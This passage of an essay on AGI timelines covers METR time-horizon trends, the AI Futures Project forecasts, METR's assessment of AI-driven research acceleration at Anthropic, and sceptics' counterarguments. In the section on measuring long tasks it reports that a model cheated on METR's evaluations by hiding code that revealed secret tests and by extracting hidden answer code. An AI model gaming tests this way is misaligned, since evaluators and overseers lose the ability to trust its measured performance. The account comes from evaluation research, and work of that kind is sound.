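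A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours. The AI usually completes them several times faster, when it completes them at all. Its chance of success varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5, for example, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its own horizon, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as one long task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

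### From minutes to hours

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's January 2026 table. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' horizons, and the correction lowered them by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The value for Opus 4.6 already includes this correction.

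The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on the first year of data included. In the release notes for its current set of tasks, METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months, for data since 2019, 131 days for data since 2023, and 89 days for data since 2024. The table supports the faster rates, since the horizon grew twelvefold in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every three and a half months. Most recent estimates are close to four months.

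The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, although counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early growth was relatively easy to achieve.

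METR warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding.

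### From hours to a month

A working month is about 167 hours, assuming a 2,000-hour year. To grow from 16 hours to 167, the horizon has to double 3.4 times, which takes about 14 months at four months per doubling and about 24 at seven. The table counts from March 2026, when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview. It also shows the dates for a working year, and for a working month at 80% reliability. The 80% dates assume that the 80% horizon stays at a tenth of the 50% horizon, roughly as it was for Claude Opus 4.6.

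| Task | Doublings needed | Every 89 days | Every four months | Every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | 3.4 | January 2027 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| Working month, 80% success | 6.7 | late 2027 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| Working year, 50% success | 7.0 | late 2027 | mid-2028 | spring 2030 |

These dates could be slightly late, since 16 hours was a lower bound. They would be too early if growth slowed, but METR has seen no sign of that.

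Treating any of these dates as the arrival of AGI requires several further assumptions. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score. The human times are also those of newcomers, and an employee who knows the project might do a month of a newcomer's work in much less time. And there may be no task length at which a company could replace a worker with AI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, admits that it doesn't know which horizon would be long enough for an AI to replace software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would.

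The tasks are also mostly about software, whereas AGI as defined here must do most kinds of cognitive work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but from different levels. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several powers of ten.

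If the growth rates are similar, a lower starting level only delays the result. Suppose that AI's horizon in some occupation is a hundred times shorter than in software. Closing that gap would take 6.6 more doublings, which is 27 months at the faster rate and 46 months at the slower rate of one doubling every seven months. AI would then do a month's work in that occupation with 80% reliability by the second half of 2030 at the faster rate, or by the end of 2033 at the slower. Both dates are less than ten years away, so a forecaster who trusts the trend can make large allowances for messy work and still accept the strong short-timeline claim. A sceptic has to argue that the trend will slow, or that some necessary abilities don't follow it.

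### Other measures of progress

METR's chart depends on one organisation's tasks, whereas Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so Epoch can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The highest score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

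Epoch found that the best score on the index had grown about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has risen by roughly 15 points a year, and it rose at about the same rate from GPT-5 to Astra. The index supports the view that progress sped up around 2024, but it doesn't show another speed-up among publicly released models in 2026.

A point on the index has no obvious meaning, but higher scores have gone along with commercial success. The AI Futures Project calculates that the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. Revenue is an imperfect measure of ability because it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, but customers have been paying for more than high test scores.

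AI has also exhausted hard benchmarks much sooner than their designers intended. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often become useless within two years because the best models score close to the maximum. Two recent ones lasted less than that:

- FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, though on a corrected and slightly smaller set.
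- ARC-AGI-3 is the set of unfamiliar puzzle environments mentioned earlier. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory.

The most striking result may be in mathematics. Zvi's *AI #196* reported in November 2026 that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It was first 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If the proof holds up, it would show that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know. But computer-checkable proofs are also an ideal target for AI training, because a computer can mark each attempt right or wrong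 without human help.

Ordinary office work is harder to grade. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Capabilities Index.

### The feedback argument

The forecasts so far assume that AI keeps improving at its recent rate. The feedback loop described earlier would make it improve faster, since AI research is largely writing code, running experiments and interpreting results, and AI is getting better at all three. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months.

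AI could speed up research without starting a runaway process, because research may get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Suppose that each successive improvement takes twice as much research work as the last. If each improvement also makes research three times as fast, the next one arrives in two-thirds of the time. If the first step takes six months, the second takes four and the third under three, and an unlimited number of steps would fit into eighteen months. (Shortages of computing power would intervene long before that.) But if each improvement makes research only 50% faster, every step takes a third longer than the last. AI would make research faster than people working alone in both cases, but the process would sustain itself only in the first.

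A forecaster therefore needs to know how much AI has sped up research, whether that speed-up is growing, and how quickly research is getting harder. Until recently, almost all the figures came from AI companies.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which measure the share of tasks rather than the share of progress. OpenAI announced the same month that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI has since classed GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for AI self-improvement, making it OpenAI's first publicly released model with that rating.

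Staff surveys give larger figures but are even harder to trust. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR had also seen in its own research that people answer such questions badly.

Higher code output is another possible sign of faster research, though a company can also produce more code by writing code it would not have bothered with before. If programmers spend half their time on other work, and that work has to grow in step with the code, then even infinitely fast coding can only double the amount they produce. Kwa, lead author on METR's time-horizon paper, used this kind of reasoning to infer the speed of Anthropic's research from a large rise in its code output. He presented the result as his own opinion and said that colleagues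 disagreed.

### METR's visit to Anthropic

The most important recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times.

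The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口*, a Chinese news report by 凤凰网 (2026), Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on this index and have gained about 29 a year since October 2025, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR tried other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, its estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 times, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times.

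METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It guessed that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this was. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is also the figure the AI Futures Project uses.

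To speed up the whole enterprise by 1.7 times, AI has to make researchers much more than 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on experiments, which need computing power that AI can't produce just by thinking faster. In informal polls reported by The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into their answers, and if everyone at a company really worked 12 times as fast, its products would probably improve at more than twice the usual rate.

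Outsiders can't check the central finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers, which is plausible, but readers have to trust METR's judgement, and METR's researchers were unsure how to interpret some of the evidence. Anthropic's index also consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more exceptional than it is.

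Including unreleased models matters a great deal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi says he thinks the newer internal models rule out the view that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise progressed at the old rate. He accepts that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that view. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so METR's estimate surprised at least some people who follow the subject closely.

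METR saw no evidence of any major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, computing power or data. But it changed its mind several times about the possible obstacles and wasn't confident in the conclusion.

### Is the loop already running?

According to METR, Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and AI makes few contributions entirely on its own, although there are signs that it will soon make more. People are still involved in every round of AI development. Whether it could continue without them depends partly on what researchers call taste, the ability to choose experiments and directions worth pursuing.

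The evidence about AI models' research taste is mixed. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. In METR's November update, however, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. An AI that can pick the better of two experiments but can't think of a useful evaluation would save researchers a lot of time but wouldn't replace them.

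Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the strongest case against a runaway loop of AI self-improvement, comparing benchmark trends with newly published data on how OpenAI and Google use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability in OpenAI's own research grew far more slowly than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would imply. Naam argues that benchmarks favour work that a computer can mark, while real research is messier, even in computer science. If AI were already driving its own improvement, it should be rapidly getting better at real AI research.

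Naam's comparison covers only about four months, and it uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR reported the acceleration. The two findings are also compatible, because researchers can work much faster with an assistant that can't finish long projects alone. But Naam's evidence is a serious problem for forecasts that extend METR's trend to month-long tasks and treat the result as an automated researcher, because those forecasts require AI to do the long projects itself.

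AI is probably speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but nobody has shown that the process can sustain itself. Showing this would require evidence that the speed-up keeps growing after each new model, even as discoveries become harder. The AI Futures Project considered a speed-up of 1.2 times for May 2026, compared with 1.7 times in November. That would be very fast growth, but both figures are rough guesses.

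### The *AI 2027* model and its successors

The original timelines model behind *AI 2027* is the best-known attempt to turn all this into dates. One of its methods started with METR's horizon in early 2025, set a horizon at which AI would be a "superhuman coder", estimated how many doublings lay between the two, and adjusted for AI speeding up the research. Because the inputs were uncertain, the calculation was run many times with different values. The result depended heavily on the shape of the growth curve. In some runs the horizon doubled at a constant rate, but in many others each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

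The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, criticized these curves in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. AI's starting capability then has little effect on the forecast, as the table shows for an invented target of 10,000 hours.

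| Starting horizon | Constant four-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 53 months | 30 months |
| 1 minute | 77 months | 35 months |

Starting from one-minute tasks instead of one-hour tasks delays the result by two years if every doubling takes the same time, but by less than five months if each doubling is faster than the last. A forecast that changes so little when AI is sixty times less capable depends much more on its assumed curve than on the measurements.

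The argument given for a curve that bends upwards is that people can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that matched them at everything would have no finite time horizon, and doubling at a constant rate never reaches an infinite one. This makes some upward bend plausible, but it doesn't establish when the bend should start or how sharp it should be. When METR compared curves for models released up to March 2025, an ordinary exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also becomes infinite at a finite date.

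Lifland didn't fully trust the model either. Its output for the superhuman coder was December 2028, but he put his own median at 2030 to allow for mistakes, and he now thinks 2030 was closer to the truth. In December 2025 the group published a replacement, the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI, human researchers and computing power combine to produce progress. Its first version still used time horizons to decide when AI could replace a company's programmers, so the dispute about curves applies to it too.

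In August 2026 the group added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. It assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when AI could replace the programmers. The uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

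This method has a clearer endpoint than the time horizon, but nobody can measure its starting point well. METR's study of programmers found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of 4. With a starting uplift of 1.2, the same calculation gives 33 months, or a date in spring 2029. The choice of starting uplift moves the date by only one year. The group's methods based on revenue and on time horizons gave similar dates, though the same few people chose the inputs for all three.

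Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts moved much earlier during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both moved slightly earlier again in August.

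METR's report on Anthropic then led to a much bigger change in forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now mostly forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive during 2027. The 35–65% probability they gave for the end of 2027, mentioned earlier, was for AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is a higher standard than AGI as defined here, so they should consider AGI by then at least as likely.

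| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much work AI leads | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of self-sustaining software progress | some time in 2027 |
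| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of them start from data about a single company, supplied either by its staff or by METR's partly redacted report. Davidson's model gives 2027 only if software progress can sustain itself, which is the point in dispute. The last method takes its date from a few unlikely runs of the AI Futures Model. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November, and the group kept only the runs in which it happened. That is a legitimate way to update a model that is basically sound, but such a surprising result is also evidence that the model isn't. The group looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

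Zvi accepts most of the evidence but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report after failing to react to earlier signs. AI Futures assumes in its forecasts that nobody will deliberately slow development, but Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slowdown and other leading companies have supported him. If they do slow down, AGI could arrive years later than forecast, even if AI Futures is right about what is technically possible.

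## What speaks against AGI within the next few years?

GPT-6 Astra's 2026 results on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath make it hard to argue that AI can't cope with unfamiliar puzzles or real mathematics, which were well-known objections to short AI timelines. Sceptics can still ask how far to trust such results, which abilities they don't cover, and whether companies can afford to sustain this pace of progress. Most of their objections are stronger against AGI in two or three years than against AGI in ten.

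### Measuring very long tasks

METR can only measure a time horizon well if it has tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, and by early 2026 it was running out of long ones. Cotra (2026), who had by then joined METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the times humans need for the long ones were more often guesses. As a result, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, the two ends of that interval are more than a year of progress apart.

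Cheating has made time horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its basic agent software. In some tasks, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts.

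| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The lowest and highest estimates differ by about 18 months of progress at the same rate, and METR considers none of them robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That seems sensible, but a measurement that METR has to interpret using the trend can't be fresh evidence for the trend.

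Poor measurement doesn't show that AI is weak, however, and cautious forecasters have often guessed too low. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. A few weeks later, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative.

METR's November update added much longer tasks, which partly answers the complaint. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, and some of the human completion times behind it are still estimates. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people,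 would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress. He couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and AI's real progress would be faster than the chart suggests.

Errors of this size are a serious problem for forecasts of AGI in a particular month of 2027, but they have little effect on forecasts of whether it will arrive by 2036.

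### Reliability

A 50% horizon is the length of task at which AI fails half the time, and few employers would accept that failure rate. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%. Even 80% is low for a project with many stages. If a project has ten stages that must all succeed, each with an independent 80% chance, it succeeds 11% of the time. To finish half of such projects, AI would need to succeed at each stage 93% of the time.

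AI can try again, though, if someone can easily tell whether it has failed. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, four independent attempts will include at least one success 94% of the time. But real attempts are not independent. GPT-5 always failed at about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, so more attempts would not raise its success rate on those tasks above about two-thirds.

METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. It can't easily check this at 99%, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. If METR is right, the demand for reliability delays AGI by a few years at most. However, the trends may not stay parallel outside METR's tests.

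### Clean tasks and ordinary work

The clear instructions and automatic scoring of METR's tasks are also ideal for reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Newsroom America explains that this method has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A sceptic can therefore argue that METR tests AI on the kind of work it is easiest to train for. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of using automatic tests. A program can, for example, pass every test and still be too badly organised to maintain.

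Naam's figures from AI companies suggest that AI can handle only much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks indicate. At 80% reliability, AI could do research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap is expected because METR's task lengths are based on how long newcomers take, and an expert on a project might be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap.

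Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* make the growth rate look less discouraging. The first two rows of the table are OpenAI's, and the others come from fitting a logistic curve, the kind METR uses, through the midpoints of the two ranges.

| AI agents on OpenAI's own research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
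| Task length at 50% success (calculated) | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success (calculated) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

These estimates are rough, because two points are very few for a curve and the 80% lengths lie far outside the ranges OpenAI reported. But on this calculation the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Naam's conclusion that progress is slow therefore depends a good deal on his choice of 80%. AI is quickly getting better at sometimes finishing half a day's research, but it is improving much more slowly at finishing short tasks reliably, which a company needs before it can leave AI unsupervised.

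There is also evidence from outside AI companies. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and collected over 60,000 ratings. AI's success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The gains were spread across many kinds of work, which is evidence against the view that AI is improving only at code.

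If the trend continues, AI will have a success rate of 88–97% on most text-based tasks by 2030. But success here means "minimally sufficient quality". No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and the study covered only tasks that a language model could attempt.

### Abilities that may be missing

AI may still lack something needed for AGI even if its scores on today's tests improve. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, Alliancy, 2026). He favours systems that learn how the physical world behaves and use that knowledge to plan. If he is right, current trends will level off before AGI, and when it arrives will depend on a method that nobody has made work yet. In 2024 he thought his own approach would take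 at least a decade.

His argument is about human-level intelligence, whereas AGI as defined here only has to do most cognitive work that people pay for. A system might do that work without understanding the world as a person does. A new method might also develop quickly once it began to work, because the money, chips and engineers are already available.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, complains in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *AGI is still a decade away* that AI models don't keep learning. A model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, normally stay fixed after training. Its user can supply documents or let it keep notes, but the model itself doesn't change when it makes a mistake. A new employee, by contrast, usually becomes much more useful over the first six months.

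Good notes may be an adequate substitute for the learning that a model lacks. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to work out the rules of each environment by acting in it, GPT-6 Astra did far better with OpenAI's own methods for managing its memory than with standard software. So software around a model can supply some of that learning, though a job takes much more learning than a puzzle. Karpathy's "decade" is also less sceptical than it sounds, because a median of ten years is on the border of the strong short-timeline claim.

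There is better evidence that AI lacks research judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome on one of the papers. These are only two cases, and researchers may be unusually harsh judges of work on their own questions. But METR's staff were just as unimpressed by the evaluations that AI designed for them.

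According to OpenAI's figures, its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Coding is supposed to be what AI does best, so the weakness extends beyond vague or creative work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still plan experiments poorly, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

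Judgement may also be slow to train. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI researchers have to manage ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model. A model practising coding can have thousands of attempts marked in the time it takes to assess one research idea.

An optimist can answer that AI needs less judgement of its own if a few people can direct a lot of AI labour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that leading companies are close to handing the execution of AI research over to AI completely. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adopts, and OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. When asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, OpenAI's researchers gave a median answer of 40% of their team's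 staff.

This is a good reason to expect faster progress towards AGI, but it doesn't show that AGI is nearly here. Much cognitive work consists of deciding what to do and noticing when a result is wrong, and people still do most of that.

### Computing power, electricity and money

Progress could also slow because its inputs stop growing so fast. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and computing power (2026), Toby Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". *METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives one reason to expect this. Time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, while companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the whole training budget by only 9% if it starts at 1% of that budget, but makes the budget five and a half times as large if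 it starts at half.

Spending can't keep growing at its present rate for long either. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies planned 77% more capital spending than in 2025. Four more years of growth at that rate would bring their annual spending to about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of what the American economy now produces in a year. Electricity is another limit. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating AI data centre had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. A site ten times that size would need almost as much power as New York City on a hot day. Companies can't build power stations and chip factories as quickly as they can train a model.

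Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If so, some of that acceleration should fade when spending slows. METR disagrees, at least about computing power, and had seen no sign of a major obstacle in the coming year.

The predicted slowdown had not appeared in METR's figures by November 2026, and even a severe one might delay AGI by less than people expect. Suppose the 80% horizon was four hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months until the end of the year, but only once a year after that. AI would then do a month's software work with 80% reliability around the end of 2029, compared with the beginning of 2028 without the slowdown. It would do a year's work in 2033 instead of early 2029. A limit on inputs is therefore a good argument against AGI in 2028, but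 AGI could be ruled out before 2036 only if progress almost stopped. *METR Time Horizons* predicts the slowdown but still says the recent rate suggests a median of three years to AGI.

### Ten uncertain steps

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 at less than 1%. They listed ten conditions for it and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had been met.

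| Condition to be met by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
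| AI doesn't cause a delay itself | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Few of these figures look absurd on their own, but multiplying many moderate probabilities gives a very small one. Ten steps at 60% each give a joint probability of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A project with ten steps can fail at any of them, and people who imagine a successful future often forget this.

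The result of this calculation depends heavily on how strongly the steps are correlated. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be easy, in which case each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, or hard, in which case each has a 30% chance. The average for every step is still 60%, but the chance of completing all ten is about 17%, almost thirty times higher than if the steps were independent, because successes tend to occur together. Someone who sees the first step succeed should raise her estimate for the second to 75%, and after two successes she should give the third 84%.

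Alternative routes have a similar effect. If engineers have two independent ways to complete each step, and each way has a 60% chance of working, the chance of completing a step is 84% and the chance of completing all ten is again about 17%. If both changes apply, the chance of completing all ten is 45%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used conditional probabilities to account for dependence between the conditions, and multiplying those is correct, but critics dispute whether they allowed enough for it. The critics replied that the conditions can substitute for one another. For instance, if researchers find algorithms much more efficient than the brain, AI may become cheap without enormous growth in chip production. Requiring every condition to be met ignores the possibility that greatly exceeding one could make up for missing another.

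Their threshold is also much higher than AGI as defined here, which requires no robots, no price limit and no supply of chips large enough to replace most workers. Without those three conditions, their other estimates imply about a 9% chance by 2043. Their 40% for fast learning also looks low for work done on a computer. They contrasted games, which an AI can practise quickly in simulation, with driving, where feedback is slow and expensive, and software has turned out to be more like games. Raising the first two probabilities to 90% brings the total to 31%, and most of the remaining doubt is about regulation and war.

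### From capability to economic effect

Even if companies build AGI soon, the economy may take much longer to change. A firm has to reorganise its work, connect AI to its records, and decide who is responsible when AI makes an expensive mistake. Some work also depends on slow physical processes. An AI could suggest a drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trials would still take years.

AI companies already show a difference between how much work AI does and what that work achieves. OpenAI's agents do nearly six days of work for each human day, but TechRadar notes that OpenAI's measures of research activity don't by themselves establish faster scientific progress. At Anthropic, METR estimated an overall acceleration of only about twofold. These companies are the most eager and best equipped to use AI, so a hospital or a tax office will probably benefit less at first.

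AGI is defined by what AI can do, so this delay in adoption isn't in itself an objection to an early date. Because of the delay, sceptics also can't infer from employment and productivity figures that AGI is far away. But slow adoption could postpone AGI indirectly. AI companies are spending heavily because they expect future revenue, and investors may stop paying for larger data centres if customers take ten years to find uses for the existing ones.

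### Surveys, panels and Metaculus

Current forecasts differ by decades, partly because they use different thresholds.

| Forecasters | What they were dating | Median or community date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system, including a robotics test | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than the top tenth of professionals at most non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
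| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are conditional, so its experts are more sceptical than "2050" suggests. They gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Half of that is 40%, which is roughly their chance of AGI by 2050, and they would not reach 50% until some years later. (Combining medians in this way is only approximate.)

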